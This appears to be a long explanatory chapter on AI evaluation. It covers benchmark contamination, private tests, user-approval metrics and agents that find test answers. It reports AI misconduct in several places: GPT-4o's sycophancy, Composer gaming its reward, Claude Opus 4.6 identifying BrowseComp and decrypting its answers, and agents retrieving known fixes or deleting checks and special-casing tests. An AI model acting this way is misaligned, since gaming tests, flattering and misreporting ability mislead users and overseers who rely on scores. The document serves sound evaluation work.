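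Their experiment on LiveCodeBench is more informative because the same algorithms still solved the 400 programming problems that o4-mini rewrote. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after their cutoffs on the original problems, but it disappeared on the rewritten ones. A similar experiment with multiple-choice questions about news events gave a mixed result. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0 but remained substantial.

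To show that rewriting can hide exposure, the team used the open model OLMo 2 and 40 papers known to be in its training data. For each question about these papers, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced how the model handled it. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of questions written by o4-mini.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues can't fully explain why the models did better on questions from after their cutoffs. They suspect that recent papers contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. Such a change in difficulty could also hide a real leak, so the shop should keep the mix of topics the same when it compares old and new tickets.

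Rewriting is more useful when the shop scores the original and rewritten versions of both the old and new tickets. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of the old tickets in their original wording and 84% after rewriting, but 82% of the new tickets in either version. Rewriting didn't make the new tickets harder, so the 6-point drop on the old ones probably comes from remembered wording. The remaining 2-point gap between the old and new tickets could come from a difference in difficulty, chance, or remembered answers that still helped after the rewriting.

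### The case for private tests

Web crawlers can't collect a test that nobody has published. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it cited its own GDPval, whose tasks experts write privately, as an example of a better approach. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, according to its *GDPval* conference slides. A model that does much better on those 220 than on the other 1,100 may have trained on the published tasks. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, though, unless OpenAI chose which tasks to publish at random.

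Outsiders can't inspect a private test for faults or confirm that its owner didn't tune a model on it. OpenAI also competes with the other companies whose models it compares. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can make rivals look better, but gives no evidence that this was the reason.

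A private test also stops being fully private once someone sends it to a closed model. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to submit GSM1k to several providers. They thought it unlikely that providers would train on it, but kept a few finished problems out of the test in case it leaked. They also promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 so that others could inspect it.

### Leaks that a private test doesn't stop

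Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue in *Benchmark Contamination* (August 2026) that a model can learn a test's answers in five ways, and that holding out the test prevents only one of them. They sort the five by what it takes to prevent them. The shop examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example in the shop | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the model trained on the test case in some form | An eval ticket gets into the fine-tuning data | Hold out the test and remove copies from training data |
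| Derivative: it trained on the source of the case | A question comes from a public help page | Track sources, or write questions that combine several |
| Temporal: it trained on the outcome | A test asks which kettle will prove faulty, but the model has read about the recall | Ask about outcomes still unknown at the training cutoff |
| Distributional: it trained on many cases with the same pattern | All refund tickets follow one common template | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, then compare scores |
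| Acquired: it finds the answer during the test | The assistant opens the closed ticket | Isolate the system and read its logs |

This claim follows more from the definitions than from an experiment, but it is a useful corrective. A private medical test written from published case reports is exposed to derivative leakage. The shop is better off writing its cases from internal records, because keeping those records out of training also prevents derivative leakage. Angulo and colleagues count this as a separate remedy because hiding the test questions alone would not prevent that leakage.

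They also propose a short disclosure form to accompany every published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata.** The score for each important group of cases, with its size and margin of error.
- **Elicitation budget.** The harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose among them.
- **Contamination controls.** For each of the five types, whether the evaluator controlled it, did not control it, doesn't know, or considers it inapplicable.
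- **Regeneration.** Whether others can use a published procedure to produce fresh test cases.

"Unknown" is a valid answer on the form because a customer of a closed model usually can't know what is in its training data. The evaluator should add whether the information can't be verified, is confidential, or was never checked. For acquired leakage, the answer applies only to one run, because the same test may be safe in one harness and exposed in another.

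Angulo and colleagues studied how much of this information evaluators already disclose. They gave two outside coders a manual and 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports developers publish with their models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. For one evaluation in each document, the coders rated each of eight items as fully reported, partly reported, not reported or not applicable.

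The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents a second time, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84, so carelessness probably wasn't the main problem.

Kappa can be misleading when almost every answer is the same. For derivative leakage, the coders agreed on 79% of documents but kappa was zero, because almost no document mentioned the subject. They really did disagree about acquired leakage, where they agreed on only 55% of documents. In ten of the 18 disputes, they differed over whether the question applied. Angulo and colleagues have since written clearer rules, but nobody has tested them yet.

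After an author settled the disputed answers, the audit found that 13% of the 38 usable documents fully reported elicitation budgets and 5% fully reported direct contamination controls. No document addressed all five types. The percentages are rough because there was so much disagreement, but a few disputed cases wouldn't change the conclusion that most evaluations leave out this information.

### Whether private tests last longer

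A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examined 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. It concludes that benchmark designers should not rely on secrecy alone.

The study's evidence on whether privacy helps prevent saturation is thin because only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. The study classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. If privacy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four private benchmarks was among the 29. So even if none of the four had been highly saturated, a simple count could not have shown at the usual 5% level that privacy helps.

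A private test can saturate without leaking if models have learned the task. Keeping a test secret is meant to make its scores trustworthy, but the study doesn't measure whether it does.

The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on the formula too. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

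where SE is the standard error of the difference, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate SE from the square root of the number of questions. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If its top scores are 90% and 88%, $S$ is about 0.8, which is high. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, $S$ would be practically zero. When the researchers tried the full sizes, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same one of five saturation bands.

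Larger tests were less saturated in their data, though the formula itself favours this result, since a larger test has a smaller standard error.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

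OpenAI then checked the tasks for faults, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

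The audit found four main faults. Overly strict tests and requirements missing from the prompt had also been found in SWE-bench Verified. Some prompts also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth fault, tests that check too little, instead helps the model by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put it at 4.1%.

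The estimate that 30% of tasks are broken may be too low, since only flagged tasks got the detailed review. If it is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% would mean the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain many of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorised fixes could explain others. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

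A cleaner test can therefore still have faults, and those faults can look like a leak. If 10% of the shop's new tickets have wrong reference answers, an assistant that handles 80% of tickets correctly will score about 72% on the new tickets. That is 8 points lower than it would score on an old set with correct reference answers, even with no leak. The shop can catch many of the faulty tickets as the GSM1k team did, by asking a second person to answer each ticket without seeing the reference answer. It should expect to discard a good number, since only about two thirds of the GSM1k problems passed that stage.

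## User approval as the measure of a good release (from 2025)

There are good reasons to let users decide which version ships. They ask new questions every day, which a model can't have memorised, and an A/B test needs no reference answers that might be wrong. But the version users like most in a short test isn't always the one that helps them most, as OpenAI learned in April 2025, when it began withdrawing a ChatGPT update three days after releasing it.

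### The GPT-4o update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also added a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

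The combined model was sycophantic, which means it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Adding a new reward can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one stays the same, because the model learns from the sum of its rewards.

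The thumbs reward looks like causal Goodharting. Helpful answers tend to earn a thumbs-up, but so does agreement, and a model can learn to agree more without helping more. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) reports a suggestion from John Schulman, who worked on the 2022 reward model experiment, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. For example, someone who has just described their own business plan is a poor judge of an answer that praises it. Combining the changes may have added an extremal effect, since testing each one alone reveals little about a model that has all of them. OpenAI reported no comparison of versions with and without each change, so both explanations are plausible guesses.

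OpenAI also selected for approval when it chose what to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. This is the regressional effect, since HH's lead may have come partly from flattery. A larger test would not have removed that error, because HH really was more popular.

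The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the same user approval OpenAI had trained the model to earn.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. In both accounts, OpenAI went ahead because the users in the test had liked the model.

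The release was complete on Friday, April 25, and users complained right away. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. But a rollback doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI kept that version for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

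OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. These changes address the failure directly, but the commercial pressure to increase usage remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Lambert denies that OpenAI made the model flatter people on purpose, and writes that the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs aren't thinking about retention. That may well be true of the trainers, but a product team that picks versions by how often users return can still end up with a flattering model without intending to.

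### Harm that an average hides

An A/B test compares averages, so a serious harm to a few people barely changes the result. After a later model came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that share to 0.08%, about 80,000 more people among 800 million users would show these signs. An A/B test would need about 1.2 million users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and someone would have to check their conversations for signs of distress. In early 2025, OpenAI wasn't yet looking for such signs.

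Short tests also miss effects that build up slowly. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) advises running a test for at least a week, and longer if the first reaction to a change may wear off. Flattery could easily please people for a week and annoy them after a month. But longer tests don't always give more precise results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that for several of Microsoft's key metrics, the margin of error did not shrink as a test went on.

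### Hearts and engagement at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a chatbot changes as user approval is given more weight in its training. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned live users to them.

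| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. So the chatbot learned to end conversations. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that weighted hearts most heavily scored best of the three on hearts, but it sometimes said goodbye on every turn to someone who was still typing.

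The gain in hearts was also tiny in absolute terms. Users reacted with a heart to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, not from users, so the size of the drop in helpfulness is less certain than its direction.

For Meta's social chatbots, engagement was the goal itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions and reports that seven of the eight deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. Meta's reward models scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time on conversations from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. With live users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats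 anything above 65% as a warning. That limit is based mostly on one failure, but the gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations was also a useful signal.

The team also tried predicting thumbs-up ratings and found the predictions unsafe to use directly as a reward. Users rarely rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

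Even a plain engagement metric can rise because less active users leave. Meta measures "depth" as the average engagement of users who engaged at all. Suppose 50 light users send 2 messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away half the light users, the average rises to 14, although the total falls from 1,100 messages to 1,050. Meta therefore also reports "breadth", the average share of days on which users were active. In this example, breadth would fall.

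### Acceptance rate in coding tools

Coding assistants have a similar metric in the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, if programmers accept 50% of 5-character suggestions and 30% of 60-character ones, the short suggestions have the higher acceptance rate but contribute an average of 2.5 characters each, compared with 18 for the long ones.

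GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, but this metric needs monitoring too. Early reinforcement learning for the new model produced longer completions with too many comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary ones.

The acceptance rate became popular largely because a GitHub study found that it correlated strongly with how productive developers felt, according to *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025). That is weak support for the metric if developers misjudge their own productivity. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by the evaluator METR in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. It also cites a study of teams that adopted Cursor, in which gains in speed faded after two months while code complexity and warnings from automatic checks kept building up. The tools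 have improved a lot since then, but the objection still applies, because a programmer accepts a suggestion long before anyone has to maintain it.

Cursor goes further and trains its Composer model directly on users' reactions, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test in which the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward. For example, it asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward.

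Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users with work to do are less likely to accept bad output that could pass a simulated test. This is convincing for code, where people soon notice if an edit doesn't work, but less so for advice, because users may enjoy a flattering answer and never find out it was wrong.

### The goblins

A reward can also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody thinks to measure. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no evaluation score fell. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin"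 in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

The number rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI split the conversations by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From these shares, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response:

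$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This result showed where the goblins appeared but not what had caused them. The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which alone could have produced them. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks may lead to both creatures and high rewards. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

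A neutral reward would score answers with goblins higher about half the time, so this is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit. It doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. To test this, OpenAI could have replaced the goblin in each answer with something ordinary and scored the answer again.

OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew at almost the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused the model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy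 mode. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

The shop can use both steps if its assistant starts apologising too much. The shop first counts apologies by topic, language and customer type. If most are in replies about late deliveries, it takes several replies to the same late-delivery ticket and checks whether its judge scores the apologetic ones higher. An overall average would not show where the apologies are concentrated or what causes them.

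### One criterion or several

Long before chatbots, people who ran online experiments were arguing about how many metrics should decide a release. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues described a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, return very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Microsoft wanted both metrics to rise in the long run, but in a short experiment they could rise because the product had got worse.

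They found a better metric by breaking the number of queries into parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users. Queries per session should go down if people find what they want sooner, though they also go down if people give up. That leaves sessions per user as the metric to increase, assuming that satisfied people return.

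Kohavi and Longbotham recommend computing hundreds of metrics to understand an experiment but basing the decision on one, the overall evaluation criterion. Experiments often improve one metric and worsen another, and if the team hasn't agreed on the trade-off in advance, it can pick whichever metric supports the release. Even if a change has no effect on any of 20 independent metrics, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement at the usual 5% level.

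The criterion can be a weighted sum of several metrics. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 textbook on online experiments, explains that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience, because a page filled with adverts would score well on revenue alone.

A weighted sum lets a large gain in one metric make up for a loss in another. With equal weights on the percentage changes in hearts and helpfulness, Meta's moderate version would score 9.7 − 4 = 5.7 and the aggressive one, which kept saying goodbye, would win with 28 − 16 = 12. The moderate version would win only if helpfulness had more than about 1.5 times the weight of hearts. No experiment can determine the right weight, because it depends on what the company values.

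Guardrail metrics limit such trades, since no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss in them. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of Microsoft's practice, lists them separately from the overall evaluation criterion. Supporters of a single criterion, such as Kohavi and Longbotham, use them too. Their example from Bing is to increase revenue per user without degrading key engagement metrics. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and under either one a team has to decide which losses are unacceptable whatever the gain. The shop should treat false promises about refunds this way, but not slightly longer replies.

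A guardrail that only requires a metric not to get significantly worse is easy to pass, because a small test can hardly ever show a significant decline. The team should instead set the largest decline it would accept and require a confidence interval that rules out anything worse. It should also use few guardrails, since each one adds another chance of blocking a good release by accident.

Using several metrics still helps in interpreting a result. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes an image-based shopping assistant, reports the time people spend on a response together with how often they scroll to its end, to distinguish careful reading from fast scrolling. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) combines the acceptance rate with the share of code that the tool writes and the share of suggestions that programmers actively dismiss. Measuring the share of code helps reveal when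 a tool has raised its acceptance rate by offering only its few highest-confidence suggestions. Interviews with developers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) likewise suggest that one or two metrics can't capture what they mean by productivity.

No set of metrics covers a problem that nobody anticipated. Lambert estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before the GPT-4o release, yet the clearest warning came from people who had talked to the model. Han and colleagues also discovered the goodbyes partly by reading conversations. Reading doesn't take long, because someone who reads 150 randomly chosen replies has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 2% of all replies.

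Noticing that an answer is flattering is easier than predicting whether users will like a feature. The usual objection to relying on expert opinion is that experts are often wrong about such predictions. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, although the people behind them had expected them all to work. If testers feel that something is off, the team can ask them for examples, write down what the examples have in common, and have people compare old and new replies without knowing which is which. At OpenAI, this would have measured the rate of sycophantic answers before the release, when testers had only a vague unease. Even if the testers had been wrong, the checks would only have delayed the release briefly.

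### Testing a short-term metric against long-term outcomes

A two-week A/B test can't measure whether customers stay for a year, so teams need a short-term metric that predicts long-term results. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) require such a metric to be measurable during the experiment and sensitive enough to show a difference. They also require that the combined criterion is believed to cause the long-term outcome.

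The causal requirement is the hardest to check. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. *Introduction and Motivation* gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more crashes are less likely to cancel, but only because heavy users see more crashes and also cancel less.

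Past experiments provide better evidence, because each one changed the product for a random group of users. The shop could test whether a thumbs-up predicts repeat purchases as follows:

1. Collect all past A/B tests, including those of versions that didn't ship.
2. For each test, compute the effect on thumbs-up after two weeks and the effect on purchases after 90 days. This requires keeping some customers on the old version for the full 90 days.
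3. Plot one effect against the other, with one point per test, and fit a line.
4. Use the line to predict the results of later tests, and check how often it gets the direction right.

The same customers produce both numbers in each test, and this can make a useless metric look good. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic customers, it will have more thumbs-up and more purchases whatever the assistant does. Let $x$ and $y$ be the true effects on the short-term and long-term metrics, and $e$ and $f$ the random errors in measuring them. If the errors are independent of the true effects, the slope of the fitted line is

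$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y) + \mathrm{cov}(e, f)}{\mathrm{var}(x) + \mathrm{var}(e)}$$

Suppose the true effects are unrelated, so $\mathrm{cov}(x, y) = 0$, and take $\mathrm{var}(x) = 1$, $\mathrm{var}(e) = 4$ and $\mathrm{cov}(e, f) = 2$. The slope is then 2/5, although raising the short-term metric does nothing for the long-term one. The shop can avoid this by randomly splitting the customers in each test and measuring thumbs-up in one half and purchases in the other. The errors are then independent, and the expected slope is zero. Each measurement is noisier with half the customers, so a real relationship will look weaker than it is.

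Han and colleagues did compare whole versions of their chatbot, but to test how well their reward model predicts hearts. Across ten versions, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. The comparison doesn't show whether more hearts make people stay, and Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

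None of the ten versions had been directly optimised for hearts, so the correlation is also weak evidence about versions that are. The shop should repeat the comparison every few releases, and immediately if it starts using thumbs-up to train its model or choose its prompts.

The long-term outcome can also be the wrong target. HH did well on daily return, so checking thumbs-up against return visits might only have strengthened OpenAI's confidence in it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study can't show whether heavy use caused the problems or the reverse, but it gives good reason not to treat more use as proof of benefit. For a support assistant, frequent return visits are usually a bad sign, because a customer whose kettle works has no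 reason to come back. The shop would learn more by asking a random sample of customers after a month whether their problem had stayed solved.

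## Systems that find the answers during the test (from 2025)

Asking customers a month later whether their problem stayed solved is too slow for most release decisions, so the shop still depends on offline tests. An assistant with tools can spoil these tests by finding the answers while it takes them. A model without tools has only its training and the prompt to work from, but one that can search the web, open files or query a database may find the answers there. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model finds the answers after training. Even a new test is exposed if the assistant can reach its answers. Angulo and colleagues call this "acquired" leakage, and whoever runs the test has to check for it on every run.

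### Answers on the live web

In search-time contamination, an agent's web search returns a page containing a test question and its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three Perplexity search agents. They logged every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of the pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. This happened for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, and for 1% to 4% of the questions in two other benchmarks. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and submitted that instead.

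On the exam, two of the agents scored 10 to 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the exam score, because it affected so few questions.

The 3.4% figure is rough because the check looked only for "huggingface" and the benchmark's abbreviation in a page's address, so it missed copies on other sites. It would also have flagged a dataset about athletes, because "athletes" contains the letters "hle". Scores fell when the agents could search only pages from before the exam's release. This suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had helped, though some of the later pages may have been legitimate sources.

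Older tests leak much more. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open agent from Alibaba on six medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate widely on revision sites. On MedMCQA, one of the six, the agent retrieved the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. A model judge identified these cases by reading the retrieved pages. On a smaller benchmark that people had also labelled, the judge found 83% of the leaked answers, with no false positives.

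The agent got 98% of the MedMCQA questions right when it had found the answer, 84% when its search had only turned up links to likely copies of the benchmark, and 62% when it had found the question's text without the answer. The last figure is probably low because the agent searched longest on the hardest questions and so came across more pages about them, since seeing the text can hardly have done harm. Comparing affected with unaffected questions can therefore overstate or understate the effect of leakage, and a rerun with the source blocked is better evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%, but the 4% figure comes from a set of 149 questions, where it amounts to about six answers.

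### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 86.81% of them correctly in a setup where one agent assigns searches to several others. A month later, it lowered the score to 86.57%. According to the changelog in the model's *System Card* (2026), this was because an improved detection program had found 11 answers that the model reached in unintended ways and that the original program had missed. The improved program found three more such answers in the single-agent setup.

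The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of the 1,266 tasks, the model recognised that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and obtained its protected answers. The other nine flagged answers were apparently ordinary leaks, where the model came across a published answer.

Both unusual cases began as normal research. In one, the model processed about 30 million tokens and made hundreds of unsuccessful searches before it reasoned that such an oddly specific question might have been written for a test. After obtaining the answer, it submitted it directly in one case and first checked it with an ordinary web search in the other. It tried the same thing in 16 more tasks and failed, and in four of those it looked for the benchmark so persistently that it never gave a usable answer. Anthropic doesn't classify this as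 a safety problem, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search.

The effect on the score was tiny, but the model's behavior matters for other tests. It searched for the answers when it was stuck, so the hardest cases are the most likely to be affected, and those are usually the cases that separate good versions from very good ones.

Running the test also left traces online, because some commercial websites turn every search into a permanent public page. The agents' queries, with their guesses and partial reasoning, became pages that later agents could read. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to how animals coordinate through marks they leave in a shared environment. The pages could point a later agent towards a promising idea even if they didn't contain the answer. If the shop's assistant puts customers' questions into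 public search tools, running the sealed set could publish parts of it in the same way.

### Answers left in the test environment

An agent may find the answer without using the web. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, many of the project copies given to agents still contained later commits (saved changes), including the one that fixed the bug. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs in 2025 for this and similar leaks. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 twice solved a task by reading a newer version of the code. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 found the secret string in an online walkthrough three times. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one solution in a configuration file, where agents found it.

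Such cases were rare in 2025 but became common with some later models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Attempts to find the fix increased when Cursor's prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

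The rise did not continue with every new model. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks, counting a violation only where the record showed that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in settings such as network access, which may explain part of these changes. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but that doesn't fully explain its lower rate, because Fable 5 had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

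A few faulty tasks can account for most of the problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a developer's audit of its own model, in which a judge flagged 24 of 500 passing attempts. The flagged attempts came from just 10 of the 89 tasks. A team that finds a leak should therefore check the other attempts at the same task first.

### Finding an answer and influencing the grader

An agent can also get an undeserved pass by influencing the grader, which requires a different remedy. Angulo and colleagues distinguish actions that affect the system's knowledge of the answer from those that affect how the scorer treats an answer that is already settled. In CAISI's logs, o4-mini passed five coding tasks by removing existing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. Blocking web access would have made no difference, because the model hadn't found any answers.

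Suppose the shop's assistant has to refund a customer. If it opens the closed ticket and copies the human agent's decision, it has found the answer, and the shop should hide that ticket. If it marks the ticket as resolved without sending money, and the test checks only the ticket's status, it has exploited the grader. The shop should then check the payment records, which the assistant can change only by making a payment.

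The assistant is often supposed to look things up. Jain points out that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses the information around it, so broad access belongs in them. The shop can check whether the live assistant would have the same information when a new customer asks the question. It would have the returns policy and might have old tickets from other customers with the same fault, but it would not have the human agent's reply to the ticket it is answering. The simplest way to apply this to old tickets is to give the assistant only documents and tickets from before the test ticket was opened, and to judge its answer by the policy in force at the time.

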